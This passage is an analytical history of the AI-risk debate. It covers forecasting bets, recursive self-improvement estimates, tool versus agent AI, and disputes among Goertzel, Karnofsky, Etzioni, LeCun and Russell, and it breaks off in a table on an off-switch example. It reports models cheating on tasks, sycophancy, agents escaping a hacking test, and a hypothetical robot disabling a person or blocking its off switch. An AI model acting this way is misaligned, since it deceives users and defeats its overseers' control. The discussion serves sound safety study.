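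Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on, because their views implied similar things about the next few years. But they gave different odds on whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, by 2025. Christiano said about 8 percent and Yudkowsky at least 16 percent. They forecast the ability itself because an official challenge on the same subject also required the program to be open source, which might have excluded a capable system. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had reached the gold-medal standard by solving five of the six problems.

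Yudkowsky's estimate was closer, but the result is weak evidence for his general view. The strength of the evidence is the ratio of the probabilities the two men gave to what happened, which is 16 percent to 8 percent, or 2 to 1. Someone who had thought them equally likely to be right should now give Yudkowsky's view about a 67 percent chance, and someone who had favoured Christiano's view by 4 to 1 should still favour it by 2 to 1. If no AI had managed it, the evidence would have been weaker still, at 92 to 84 in Christiano's favour. Yudkowsky's "at least 16 percent" leaves room for a higher number, and if he had committed himself to 40 percent, the ratio would have been 5 to 1 in his favour.

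The question was also a poor test of smoothness, because gradual improvement in reasoning can look like a sudden leap in exam results. If a proof needs ten correct steps in a row, a program that gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes the proof in about 11 percent of its attempts. At 95 percent per step it succeeds in 60 percent of attempts, and at 99 percent in 90 percent. Christiano may therefore have been wrong about how soon the medal would come rather than about whether progress would be smooth.

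### What measurements showed by 2026

A combined score covering many tests is a better guide to smoothness than any one contest. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes one called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch reported that the best score had risen about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before it, at about 15 points a year. Epoch's September 2026 figures showed a rise of about 14 points a year since September 2024. Progress on the index sped up once and then held roughly steady, which fits neither strictly smooth progress nor the start of an explosion.

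METR's main measure shows a similar but sharper acceleration. It estimates the length of task that an AI can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR found that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. METR later lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20 percent, and it warns that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. If progress has sped up again since the best models reached that limit, this measure would not show it.

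Neither curve shows why progress sped up. Companies have been adding researchers and computers quickly, which would produce rapid growth even if AI contributed nothing to its own improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the two causes by asking whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. Its model has the same three outcomes as the equation above. If a 1 percent improvement in AI algorithms raises the rate of further improvement by less than 1 percent, growth gradually slows. If it raises the rate by exactly 1 percent, growth is exponential, and if it raises the rate by more than 1 percent, growth accelerates.

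To find out which case applies, they multiplied three quantities. They estimated the first at about 1, meaning that a given percentage increase in research effort produces about the same percentage improvement in algorithms, since both have roughly tripled each year. From Epoch's data they estimated that a 1 percent improvement in algorithms raises capability by about 6.5 percent, on a scale where each index point multiplies capability by about 2.7. They had almost no direct evidence for the third quantity, which is how much research effort increases as AI improves. For the product to exceed 1, this quantity must be more than 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra index point would have to add about 15 percent to research effort.

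Cunningham and colleagues then made a rough estimate of the real figure. Engineers at Anthropic had reported that using Claude made them four times as productive. Between February 2025, when such help had no clear benefit, and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 index points. A fourfold increase over 16 points means that each point raised productivity by about 9 percent, compounded. That is below the threshold, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. On this estimate, AI is not yet improving itself fast enough to keep accelerating without more people and computers.

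The margin is smaller than it looks, because 9 percent is an average. If the engineers' whole gain had come from the last nine points and none from the first seven, the recent return would be at about the threshold. There are signs that the return has been rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The figures come from different years and companies, and nobody has measured the returns in a controlled experiment across successive models. This evidence is enough to doubt that a runaway process had begun by September 2026, but not enough to predict that one won't begin soon.

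Even crossing the threshold might not lead to an intelligence explosion. Good had thought that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" produce one, but Cunningham and colleagues show how it could stall. Suppose that two processes each use half the computing power needed to train a model, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The total computing power needed falls only by about half, because the other process still needs as much as before. Progress would speed up and then slow until AI could improve the second process too. AI might also become much better at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as making programs run faster, but improve more slowly at tasks that need judgement or slow experiments.

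*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds to this kind of model the delay between an improvement in AI and its benefit to researchers. A company must train, test and release a new AI system before using it to build the next. If that takes months, each round of feedback would take months too, even if the feedback were strong enough to sustain itself, and an explosion within hours would require the AI to find a faster way to improve itself.

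### Smooth progress and control

The speed of progress affects how safe it is. Cunningham and colleagues note that sudden increases in capability would leave less time to add safeguards, and Shah's hope that researchers will fix problems as they come up depends on having that time. But smooth progress can still be too fast for people to manage. Yudkowsky used the example of a nuclear reactor in which each neutron leads, on average, to 1.0006 more. Under the wrong conditions, the reactor's output can double in a tenth of a second, and this growth, though smooth, can kill the operators before they have time to react.

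Sharing the gains among many projects, as Hanson expected, would make it less likely that one machine would seize power, but people might still lose control to all the machines together. If Hanson's economy of AIs doubled every month, improvements might pass easily between machines while human brains stayed as they were. Yudkowsky compared people in such an economy to a country that nobody can invest in and that can't adopt new technology.

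A machine's behaviour can also change suddenly even if its abilities improve gradually. For instance, a machine might be rewarded by a program that is meant to recognise human happiness but mistakenly gives some other pattern a higher score. The machine would make people happy until it was able to produce that pattern, and would then switch to producing it. Even if its abilities improved by the same small amount every month, its engineers would have more reason to trust it each month until the switch.

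## Had the alarmed side made its case?

In 2010 the case for alarm was still scattered across blog posts like those in the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. People who asked the Singularity Institute for the basics could read the Sequences, a series of posts by Yudkowsky totaling more than a million words, or a chapter he had written for an academic book. One LessWrong reader tried to write about Yudkowsky's side of the debate, filling the gaps in the argument with his best guesses, and still ended up with very little.

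Over the next two years, several people who took the subject seriously asked the institute for something better. In June 2010 the charity evaluator GiveWell (2010) wrote on its blog that AI carried enormous risks and upsides, and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. But it did not think donating to the institute was a strong way to do good.

### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

In 2008 the Singularity Institute helped fund OpenCog, Ben Goertzel's open-source project to build AGI, and Goertzel had held the title of director of research at the institute. When he described his latest work on his blog in 2010, several readers told him that building an AGI without a proof of its friendliness amounted to killing everyone. Some hoped he would fail, and one compared him to the perpetrators of the Holocaust. He replied on 29 October in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and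 Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), which the technology-ethics institute IEET also published.

The Scary Idea, as Goertzel stated it, is that progress towards advanced AGI without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI" is highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race. He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, and objected only to the claim that this was highly likely. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had not found a clear logical argument for it, so he put one together from four premises:

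- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to people.
- Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values might soon drift towards values that leave little or no room for people.
- A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
- A hard takeoff is very likely to end badly unless it starts from an AGI that is provably friendly.

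Goertzel thought the conclusion followed from the premises, but he did not accept them. He found the first premise reasonably plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings. He thought human value was fairly robust, since it had changed over time and already took many forms. He expected gradual progress until a machine had very obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and a hard takeoff only after that. He thought nobody could estimate the odds of the takeoff's possible outcomes before experimenting with early AGIs.

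Goertzel's argument about human value misses what Yudkowsky meant by fragility. In 2009 Yudkowsky imagined a mind with every human value except boredom. Such a mind might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. People's values have changed a great deal, but the people who held them all had much the same psychology, including boredom. A machine might lack some part of that psychology that nobody had thought to mention. Goertzel could have challenged the first premise more strongly, because engineers do not pick minds at random.

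He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof would depend on assumptions about physics that scientists might later revise, and on an exact definition of safety that nobody had. He had sketched a design that might allow such a proof, but it needed far too much computing power to build. He proposed instead to make early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study their ethics by experiment. People could then decide whether to go on, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over them. He argued that waiting would also do harm, because advanced AGI could cure diseases, and suggested that anyone who avoided building it out of speculative worry was "killing my grandma".

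Whether this plan is safe depends on the third premise. If an artificial toddler could improve itself into a superintelligence within days, the experiment itself would cause the catastrophe. So far Goertzel has been right about this, since companies built and studied many weak language models before they had strong ones, and none of the weak ones rapidly improved itself into a superintelligence. But he expected humanity to decide the next steps collectively, and competing companies have mostly decided them on their own.

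One of Goertzel's critics on LessWrong argued that an AI's goals would not keep drifting. An AI with vague and changing goals would eventually work out how to build a successor with fixed ones, and it would want to for the same reason that a machine built to make paperclips would keep that goal. Whatever goals it had at that moment would then become permanent. If Goertzel expected his AI to settle on good goals before then, the critic argued, he was working on Friendly AI himself and disagreed only about the technique. The critic also admitted that the later steps of the case were hard to support with technical arguments. Another reader questioned Goertzel's claim that Bostrom rejected the Scary Idea and asked for a reference.

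Bostrom eventually made the case much more fully in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Goertzel was not persuaded, and replied in a 2015 article also called *Superintelligence*.

### Two dialogues and a survey

In January 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who had recently become the institute's executive director, began a public exchange with Goertzel. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) opens with a list of things Muehlhauser thought they both believed: that AGI was likely within the century, that it might destroy humanity, and that a good outcome would take careful effort. Muehlhauser suspected that their real disagreement was about how to reason. He treated probability theory as an ideal that people and machines should approximate. Goertzel replied that the mathematical arguments for this ideal assume unlimited computing power, so they have little bearing on real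 minds.

Goertzel and Muehlhauser came closer to the control problem when they discussed whether a highly intelligent machine could have a stupid goal. Goertzel defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. By that definition, a highly intelligent machine could have the goal of reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Yet he felt that this goal was stupid, "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser answered that it was stupid only by the standard of Goertzel's own goals. Goertzel still needed a mechanism that would make a capable machine share his intuition, and he admitted that he did not have all the answers.

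Later in the exchange, Goertzel called it almost obvious that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value. A reader could not understand how he could accept this and still find the institute's alarm puzzling. But Goertzel had said much the same in 2010. He thought a catastrophe was possible but had not yet seen an argument that it was likely.

Muehlhauser also held a dialogue that year with Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University. Wang expected a machine's motives to come from its experience as well as its design, because a learning system would derive new goals from its original ones, and the new goals could become independent of them. Its makers therefore could not guarantee its behaviour in advance and would have to educate it. This undermines the hope of proving a design safe before switching it on, but it is not very reassuring, because a machine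 can learn what its teachers value without coming to value it, as Hibbard's critics had pointed out. One LessWrong reader got the impression that Wang was being polite to people he considered crackpots.

Goertzel had claimed that most AI researchers would find his experimental approach sensible. Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong member who had become one of the institute's most persistent critics, surveyed researchers by email in 2011 and 2012. He asked them by what year they thought there would be a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence, how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction, and whether it was important to make AI provably friendly before building it.

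Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, answered 2018, 2028 and 2050. He put the chance of extinction within about a year of human-level AI at maybe 5 percent or maybe 50, and said he didn't think anyone had a good estimate. Nils Nilsson of Stanford, one of the field's pioneers, gave 2030, 2050 and 2100 for machines that could do about 80 percent of human jobs. He put the chance of extinction during the century at 0.01 percent. Michael Littman, who made the comparison with airbags, thought the chance was practically zero. He also thought provable friendliness was impossible, and said people weren't provably friendly either.

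These numbers are hard to compare because Legg assumed that human-level AI had arrived, while Nilsson estimated the risk over the whole century. Kruel also heard only from people he chose to write to and who chose to reply. Still, the answers show that some experts shared the institute's concern and others thought it baseless. Nilsson's and Legg's dates for a 50 percent chance of human-level AI were only 22 years apart, so most of their disagreement about extinction must have come from something other than timing.

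### Karnofsky's challenge

Donors had repeatedly asked Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-executive director, to evaluate the institute. In 2011 he discussed it with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported it. They published an edited account of a phone call and about six weeks of emails (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the call. Tallinn said that working on AI safety was like trying to defuse a bomb. Amodei replied that there might not be a bomb, or that it might look so different from what they imagined that their attempts to defuse it would set it off.

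Karnofsky published his conclusions on LessWrong in May 2012, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He considered reducing the risk of human extinction a promising cause for donors, but advised them not to give to the institute. He later changed his mind about much of this. His complaints about the organisation included its lack of impressive endorsements and a theft of $118,803, or about 22 percent of a year's budget. He also thought an organisation that aimed partly to raise awareness of a danger should have been able to explain it clearly.

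After reading a draft, Muehlhauser commented that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct, especially those about the institute's past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered by the institute in clear writing. He put tool AI, Karnofsky's main theme, in the second group. In the comments on the post, he listed what the institute had lacked before September 2011, including a strategic plan and a working donor database. He said that as an intern in April 2011 he had felt uncomfortable asking people to donate, and that the institute had tried "every method except the method of trying". He later agreed that its arguments were often vague, and explained that writing out hundreds of arguments and replies in precise language took a lot of time and money.

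The institute was still short of written work more than a year later. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (October 2013), Yudkowsky said to Karnofsky that he needed to describe a set of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps with a first draft on Facebook.

### Launching a Friendly AI

In one respect, Karnofsky was more pessimistic than the institute. He imagined that the institute had built an AGI it believed to be friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and best-qualified people had checked the argument for its safety. If the institute then let the AGI reshape the world, he put the chance of an outcome as bad as one caused by an unfriendly AI at more than 90 percent.

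Karnofsky quoted a comparison with cryptography by Wei Dai, a LessWrong member. Cryptographers have spent decades learning to prove that codes are secure, yet people still break codes that were proved secure, because the proof contains a mistake or its definition of security leaves something out. Karnofsky added that the programmers' values might be disastrous in some way nobody had foreseen, or that the machine might have a flawed picture of the world. His main reason was that complicated plans usually fail if nobody can test and correct them along the way.

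Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a proof to guarantee safety. He thought a machine might work if its makers had proved that its goals would stay stable, but was certain to fail if they had proved nothing. He also asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that all those clever people would miss something, since human values are complicated but not infinitely so. This is a fair objection to Karnofsky's number, but it doesn't answer his point about testing. If one mistake is enough for disaster, the checkers have to find every mistake before the machine runs. Muehlhauser replied that a poor chance was better than none, which is true only if there is no safer kind of machine to build.

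### How many steps does the argument need?

Karnofsky also called the institute's scenario "far more specific and conjunctive than it appears at first glance". "Conjunctive" means that several things all have to be true. For the institute's theory to save the world, people would have to build AGI, and it would have to pursue goals of its own and become too powerful to correct before anyone could react. Its goals would have to be bad unless someone had worked out beforehand how to make them good. And a theory developed long before the AGI would have to be useful to whoever built it.

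If five steps each have a 90 percent chance of happening, the chance that all five happen is 59 percent. If each has a 50 percent chance, it is only 3 percent. So someone can find every step fairly believable and still have good reason to reject the whole argument.

This multiplication is correct only if each number is the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. People who feel unsure about five claims and write down 50 percent for each are usually estimating them separately, though the claims may be true or false together. Suppose the steps all depend on how easily machines can improve themselves. If it is easy, each step has a 90 percent chance, and if it is hard, each has a 10 percent chance. If easy and hard are equally likely, each step alone has a 50 percent chance, but the chance that all five happen is about 30 percent, compared with about 3 percent from multiplying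 the five separate estimates.

Muehlhauser replied that the case for worrying about AI depended on fewer things being true than people thought, because several paths could lead to the same outcome, much as evolution has produced eyes in several ways. Tallinn had already mentioned to Karnofsky that a program might rewrite itself, or that scientists whose minds had been copied into computers might work fast enough to build an AGI in a very short time. If three independent routes to disaster each have a 20 percent chance, the chance of at least one is 49 percent. The routes are probably not independent, though. If all three require AGI, AGI has a 50 percent chance, and each route then has a 40 percent chance, the total falls to 39 percent, which is still nearly twice the 20 percent chance of any one route.

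This reply is a good defence of the claim that AI is dangerous, but a poor defence of the institute's research. Any of the routes could lead to disaster, while a theory of friendliness has to suit the route that people actually take. Karnofsky objected mostly to the theory. He thought there was a more than 90 percent chance that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would come to seem nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

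He was about half right. The companies that built the leading language models trained them on examples and ratings, rather than writing down a utility function and proving it safe. But the difference between good and bad goals still matters. Karnofsky had suggested that this difference might disappear in practice, because programmers often judge a program's intelligence by how helpful it is. IBM's engineers, for example, could judge their quiz-playing program Watson only by whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would. More recent models can be intelligent without being helpful. OpenAI's o3 could do difficult research tasks, but it cheated on some of them even though it could identify cheating as something its users would not want.

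Tallinn had used the same objection against Karnofsky in 2011. Karnofsky expected the first AGI would probably only give advice, though he thought a greedy or malicious user could do great harm with it. Tallinn pointed out that this scenario also required the AGI to work without side effects, and required that nobody could ever use it to make a more dangerous kind. He gave the scenario a less than 10 percent chance because it had "too many ANDs", and probably less than 1 percent after considering other evidence. Karnofsky answered that any prediction can be rewritten as a long list of conditions that must all be true. He was right, and this also weakens the objection he published a year later. The number of conditions depends on how finely someone divides the story, so a critic still has to show which ones are doubtful.

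### Tool AI and agent AI

Karnofsky was especially bothered that the institute had published almost nothing about tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which compares possible routes, scores each for distance and traffic, and shows the user the best one. The user can follow the route, ask for another or ignore it. In his account, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would score highest. A tool then explains that action and its likely results to a person, while an agent carries it out.

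He thought nearly all existing software could run as a tool, so people should expect the same of AGI unless given a reason not to. A tool would have no motive to deceive its users. They could ask it for help with designing a safe agent and test its suggestions, and its help might make any earlier theory of friendliness unnecessary. He argued that the institute was promoting the more dangerous approach by concentrating on agents.

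In his emails, Karnofsky had sketched such a tool as a few lines of code. One function works out what the user wants. Another uses a fixed collection of data to predict the result of each possible action. The program then reports the action with the best predicted result. Karnofsky asked Tallinn which function worried him, and Tallinn chose the one that makes predictions, fearing that a machine might seize resources to calculate its answer and even turn the planet into computers. Karnofsky replied that a program can calculate what an action would do without performing it, as people do when they think ahead. He had the better argument for programs that run a fixed calculation on fixed data.

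Tallinn's other argument was stronger. He said anyone could turn the tool into an agent by adding a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queried it for what to do and did it. Such a program might query the tool for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then send them. He also expected groups with rival machines to be under great pressure to cut the time their machines spent waiting for a person. Karnofsky agreed that the master program would probably be easy to add, but he thought people would not connect a powerful tool to anything that could act until they were very confident it was safe.

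Yudkowsky replied to the published post in June 2012. He pointed out that no program could check every possible action, as Karnofsky's sketch required. Even for Rubik's Cube, researchers took about 30 years to write a program that could solve any position in at most 20 moves. A machine that found better plans than people could on any subject would need to do original research and write new programs, not just score a list of possible actions.

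He also thought the reporting step hid most of the difficulty. A chess program may base a move on a search through billions of positions, which no user could read. If the makers told the machine to choose plans that people would understand and accept, it might learn to manipulate those people. In an example he borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine reports that death is certain and close, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost.

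In a milder case, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the updated model flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. The company said that a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to this behavior. The model could cause trouble through its answers alone, by influencing the people who read them.

Yudkowsky conceded that a machine that only gave advice might be the best design. He denied that the institute had been negligent in not discussing it, since Good, Minsky and the leading AI textbook had not treated it as the obvious solution either. He argued that people would need experts in Friendly AI to judge whether such a machine was safe. But he admitted that he had made little progress in stating precisely what people gain when a human has to approve a machine's suggestions. This was a serious gap, because human approval is the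 whole difference between Karnofsky's tool and his agent.

In the comments, Karnofsky and Yudkowsky argued about whether people could understand a tool's advice. Karnofsky pointed out that programmers had often built displays that made complicated software understandable. Yudkowsky gave the example of the winning entry in a competition to predict how Netflix customers would rate films. It combined 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be hard to say why it made any particular recommendation. Large neural networks have since made the problem worse. Their developers can inspect every number inside a model but often can't explain its answer.

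### From answering to acting

The first widely used language models were mostly tools. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, wrote answers and left people to decide what to do with them. This was closer to what Karnofsky had expected than to the institute's picture of an agent maximising a utility function, and it gave researchers time to experiment. One commentator wrote in 2023 that both sides had been fairly wrong, because the models were more general than believers in tool AI had predicted but also "extremely non-agentic".

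That was already beginning to change. Within weeks of GPT-4's release in March 2023, a developer published Auto-GPT, a program that prompted the model for the next step towards a goal, carried it out, fed the result back and prompted the model again. This was very nearly Tallinn's master program. Auto-GPT often got stuck repeating steps, but AI companies then trained models for this kind of work. By 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were selling agents that could edit files and run programs for users.

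Karnofsky was right that powerful AI could start out as a tool, but wrong that people would keep it as one until they were very confident. Agents save their users time, which was the pressure Tallinn had described. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 got out during a test of their hacking skills, even though such a test gave their makers reason to know they might be dangerous.

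Karnofsky did better with a more modest prediction. He had suggested that developers could gradually give a tool more freedom to collect data, and stop reviewing its proposals where experience had shown that reviews were unnecessary. Many coding agents work roughly like this. They ask permission before running a command, but the user can turn this step off. The system is close to Karnofsky's tool until the user does so, after which the same model is an agent. Users may turn the step off because the agent has proved reliable, or just because the requests are annoying.

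Karnofsky had also considered what would happen if people raced to build agents. He argued that anyone reckless enough to release one to gain power would also ignore Friendliness theory, so the remedy would be security measures to stop them. This is a good argument about reckless people, but OpenAI was running a test and did not mean to release anything. Better security might have contained its agents. But a company that wants to sell agents has to let them act outside a sealed test, where they need to behave well even when nobody is checking each step.

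## What happened when the argument reached scientists and the press?

In 2008, while Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing on a blog, the main scientific society for AI research began its own inquiry. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), asked a panel of leading researchers to think about the long-term future of their field. AAAI wanted them to address "the myths and potential realities" behind people's anxieties, and to consider whether researchers needed guidelines or policies to constrain autonomous machines.

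Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. After several months of emails and phone calls, its members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the dangers of altering genes. Horvitz and Selman (2009) limited the comparison in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, noting that the biologists had met urgently, during a moratorium on some of their research, while AI researchers were openly a little disappointed with their own field's progress.

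The panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. One of its three groups suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. But the panel also saw value in research on understanding and verifying what complex programs might do. Some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely one was. It would have made more sense to do that work before reassuring the public.

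Horvitz and Selman did not explain why the scientists were comfortable. The closest their report comes to a reason is the slow pace of progress, which suggests that powerful machines were far away but not that people would be able to control them. About five years later, Selman recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* that warnings had come from outside the field and had seemed too alarmist to the panel. By then a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. They had changed their view of how fast the field was moving, and Selman mentioned no new argument about control.

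### The warnings of 2014

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014, set out the case of the alarmed in full, as critics of the Singularity Institute had asked. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence with almost any goal would try to preserve itself, keep its goal and gather resources, so people had to solve the control problem before they built one. The book opens with a fable in which sparrows go looking for an owl chick to raise as a servant, and only one of them thinks they should first work out how to tame it.

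In August the book reached the *New York Times* science bestseller list. Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, endorsed it on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially "more dangerous than nukes". In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could "spell the end of the human race".

Journalists often explained the worry by pointing to films. The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) summed up Musk's fear as the idea that machines smarter than people could turn against us, and referred readers to *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Bostrom's machine causes harm by pursuing the goal its makers gave it, without turning against anyone. Readers who knew only the film version could dismiss the worry by pointing out that machines have no hatred or ambition.

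The computer scientist Jaron Lanier thought that even the serious version was a myth. In *The Myth Of AI*, published on Edge that November, Lanier (2014) objected to the story that algorithms were leading to a new form of life, though not to the algorithms themselves. He compared the story to a religion that enriches its priests. His example was machine translation. Researchers had tried for about three decades to write a compact program that could translate between languages, but they succeeded only when they matched phrases against an enormous number of human translations. The companies that run these services need new examples every day because slang and the news keep changing, yet they credited the machine and paid the translators nothing.

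When discussing machines taking over, Lanier imagined a cheap drone that anyone could print at home and use to kill people. He thought it would not matter whether teenagers, terrorists or an AI sent the drones out, because the danger lies in the drone, and society has to control such devices whoever directs them. In his view, talk of AI let people in the technology business avoid that political problem.

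Lanier was right that society should control such drones in any case. But once people try to stop the drones, it matters who or what directs them. Police can arrest teenagers, and a random process won't change its tactics. A machine that could plan better than the police might look for other devices to use, or persuade people to make more drones.

Russell replied on Edge in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), and Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), republished much of it. His concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". As with OpenAI's boat-racing program, the trouble comes from what the objective leaves out. Russell wrote that if a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often set the others to extreme values.

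For example, suppose a machine runs a farm and its objective counts only the wheat. The farmer also cares about the river, but the objective doesn't include it. If another tonne of fertiliser adds even one kilogram of wheat, the machine will spread it, however much that harms the river. The machine would leave the river alone if polluting it did not help the harvest.

This argument doesn't depend on believing that the machine is alive, so Lanier's comparison with religion doesn't apply to it. Russell also denied that anyone in the field wanted to regulate basic research. He wanted AI researchers to treat safety as part of their subject, as fusion researchers treat containment, and to aim for intelligence that was "provably aligned with human values". That goal faces the difficulty Goertzel had raised in 2010, since nobody can prove that a machine matches human values without stating exactly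 what those values are.

### A letter both camps could sign

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, held its first conference in Puerto Rico and then published an open letter. The letter's first signatories numbered more than 150 and included Hawking, Musk and Russell. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and had served on the AAAI panel, also signed, although he thought one-sided coverage of the risks was damaging AI's reputation.

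Tegmark was looking for common ground, and the wording shows how he found it. The letter called the potential benefits of AI huge, mentioned the possible end of disease and poverty, and asked for research on avoiding "pitfalls". It gave no date for advanced AI and no probability of disaster. An attached document divided the research into four areas:

- verification, which asks whether engineers built the system right
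- validity, which asks whether they built the right system
- security against attackers
- control, which asks whether people can fix a system that its makers built wrong

Both someone who cared only about self-driving cars and someone who feared superintelligence could want all four. The document mentioned the possible loss of control of a superintelligence as a question for research. People who signed the letter therefore agreed about what to do next, though they still disagreed about how worried to be. One headline nevertheless said that experts had pledged to "rein in" AI research, although they had asked for more of it.

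### What Etzioni's poll measured

In September 2016 Etzioni published an article in *MIT Technology Review* arguing that few experts believed AI was a threat to humanity. His evidence was a one-question poll that gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, AAAI sent the question to 193 of its fellows, senior researchers whom the society had honoured, and 80 replied. None expected superintelligence within 10 years. Six expected it in 10 to 25 years, 54 in more than 25 years, and 20 answered "never". Etzioni described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and by that description 74 of the 80 answers supported his argument.

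Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell answered Etzioni point by point in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, beginning with his claim that experts saw no threat. They wrote that Etzioni hadn't asked about a threat, but that Bostrom had in a survey of the most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity.

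Etzioni also thought his results contradicted Bostrom's. Dafoe and Russell found them consistent, because most of Bostrom's respondents had put the date for a 50 percent chance of human-level AI more than 25 years away. Bostrom's case also didn't depend on an early date, and he had written in the book that he did not claim a breakthrough was near. Russell, one of the best-known people on the alarmed side, had himself answered "more than 25 years", and Etzioni had counted that answer as evidence that experts were calm.

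Etzioni's last complaint was that gloomy predictions ignored the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell compared this to telling engineers who study meltdowns that they have forgotten about cheap electricity. They also recalled that in September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting energy from atoms "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later.

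Dafoe and Russell were plainly right on the main point, because the poll measured expectations about timing and Etzioni drew a conclusion about danger from it. Their own evidence was weaker than they made it sound. The 15 percent figure combines catastrophe with effects that are bad on balance, so a researcher worried about mass unemployment would count towards it. The Rutherford story is a good warning against confident denials, but people remember it because the denial failed so quickly, and many other predicted technologies have never arrived.

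Etzioni published a friendly response in which he agreed that the press had misrepresented Bostrom and apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He did not answer the objection that his poll hadn't asked about danger. His view was milder than his headline, as he told Inverse that malevolent AI was a reasonable thing to think about over 50 or 100 years.

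He later made that view easier to test by naming signs that would show AGI was getting close. The forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* lists them, including fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and limited versions of the Turing test. One such test was the Winograd schema, a short puzzle about which person or thing a pronoun refers to. Language models have since learned to solve these puzzles, and driverless taxis are in service. By Etzioni's standard, people had more reason to worry by 2026 than when he wrote the list.

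### Does a machine need a survival instinct?

In September 2019, Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI research, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made a different case for calm in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our own evolution. Orangutans are highly intelligent, but they live mostly alone and the females don't seek dominance. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but machines have never gone through it and will have whatever goals people give them.

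LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where Russell and several other researchers replied. The forum post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on.

Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch it off before it finishes, but the robot has a button that would disable the person. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is 1 percent. The robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. It therefore presses the button, even though nobody gave it an instinct to survive or a wish for power.

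LeCun and Zador had several answers, and changing the numbers shows what each one achieves.

| The situation | Leave the person alone | Stop the person | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's example | 0.99 | 1 | Stop the person |
| The robot's attack fails 5 percent of the time, and people destroy it | 0.99 | 0.95 | Leave the person alone |
| Attacks always work, but designers subtract 1,000 for harming anyone | 0.99 | −999 | Leave the person alone |
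| The same penalty, but the robot can harmlessly block its off switch | 0.99 | 1 | Block the switch |

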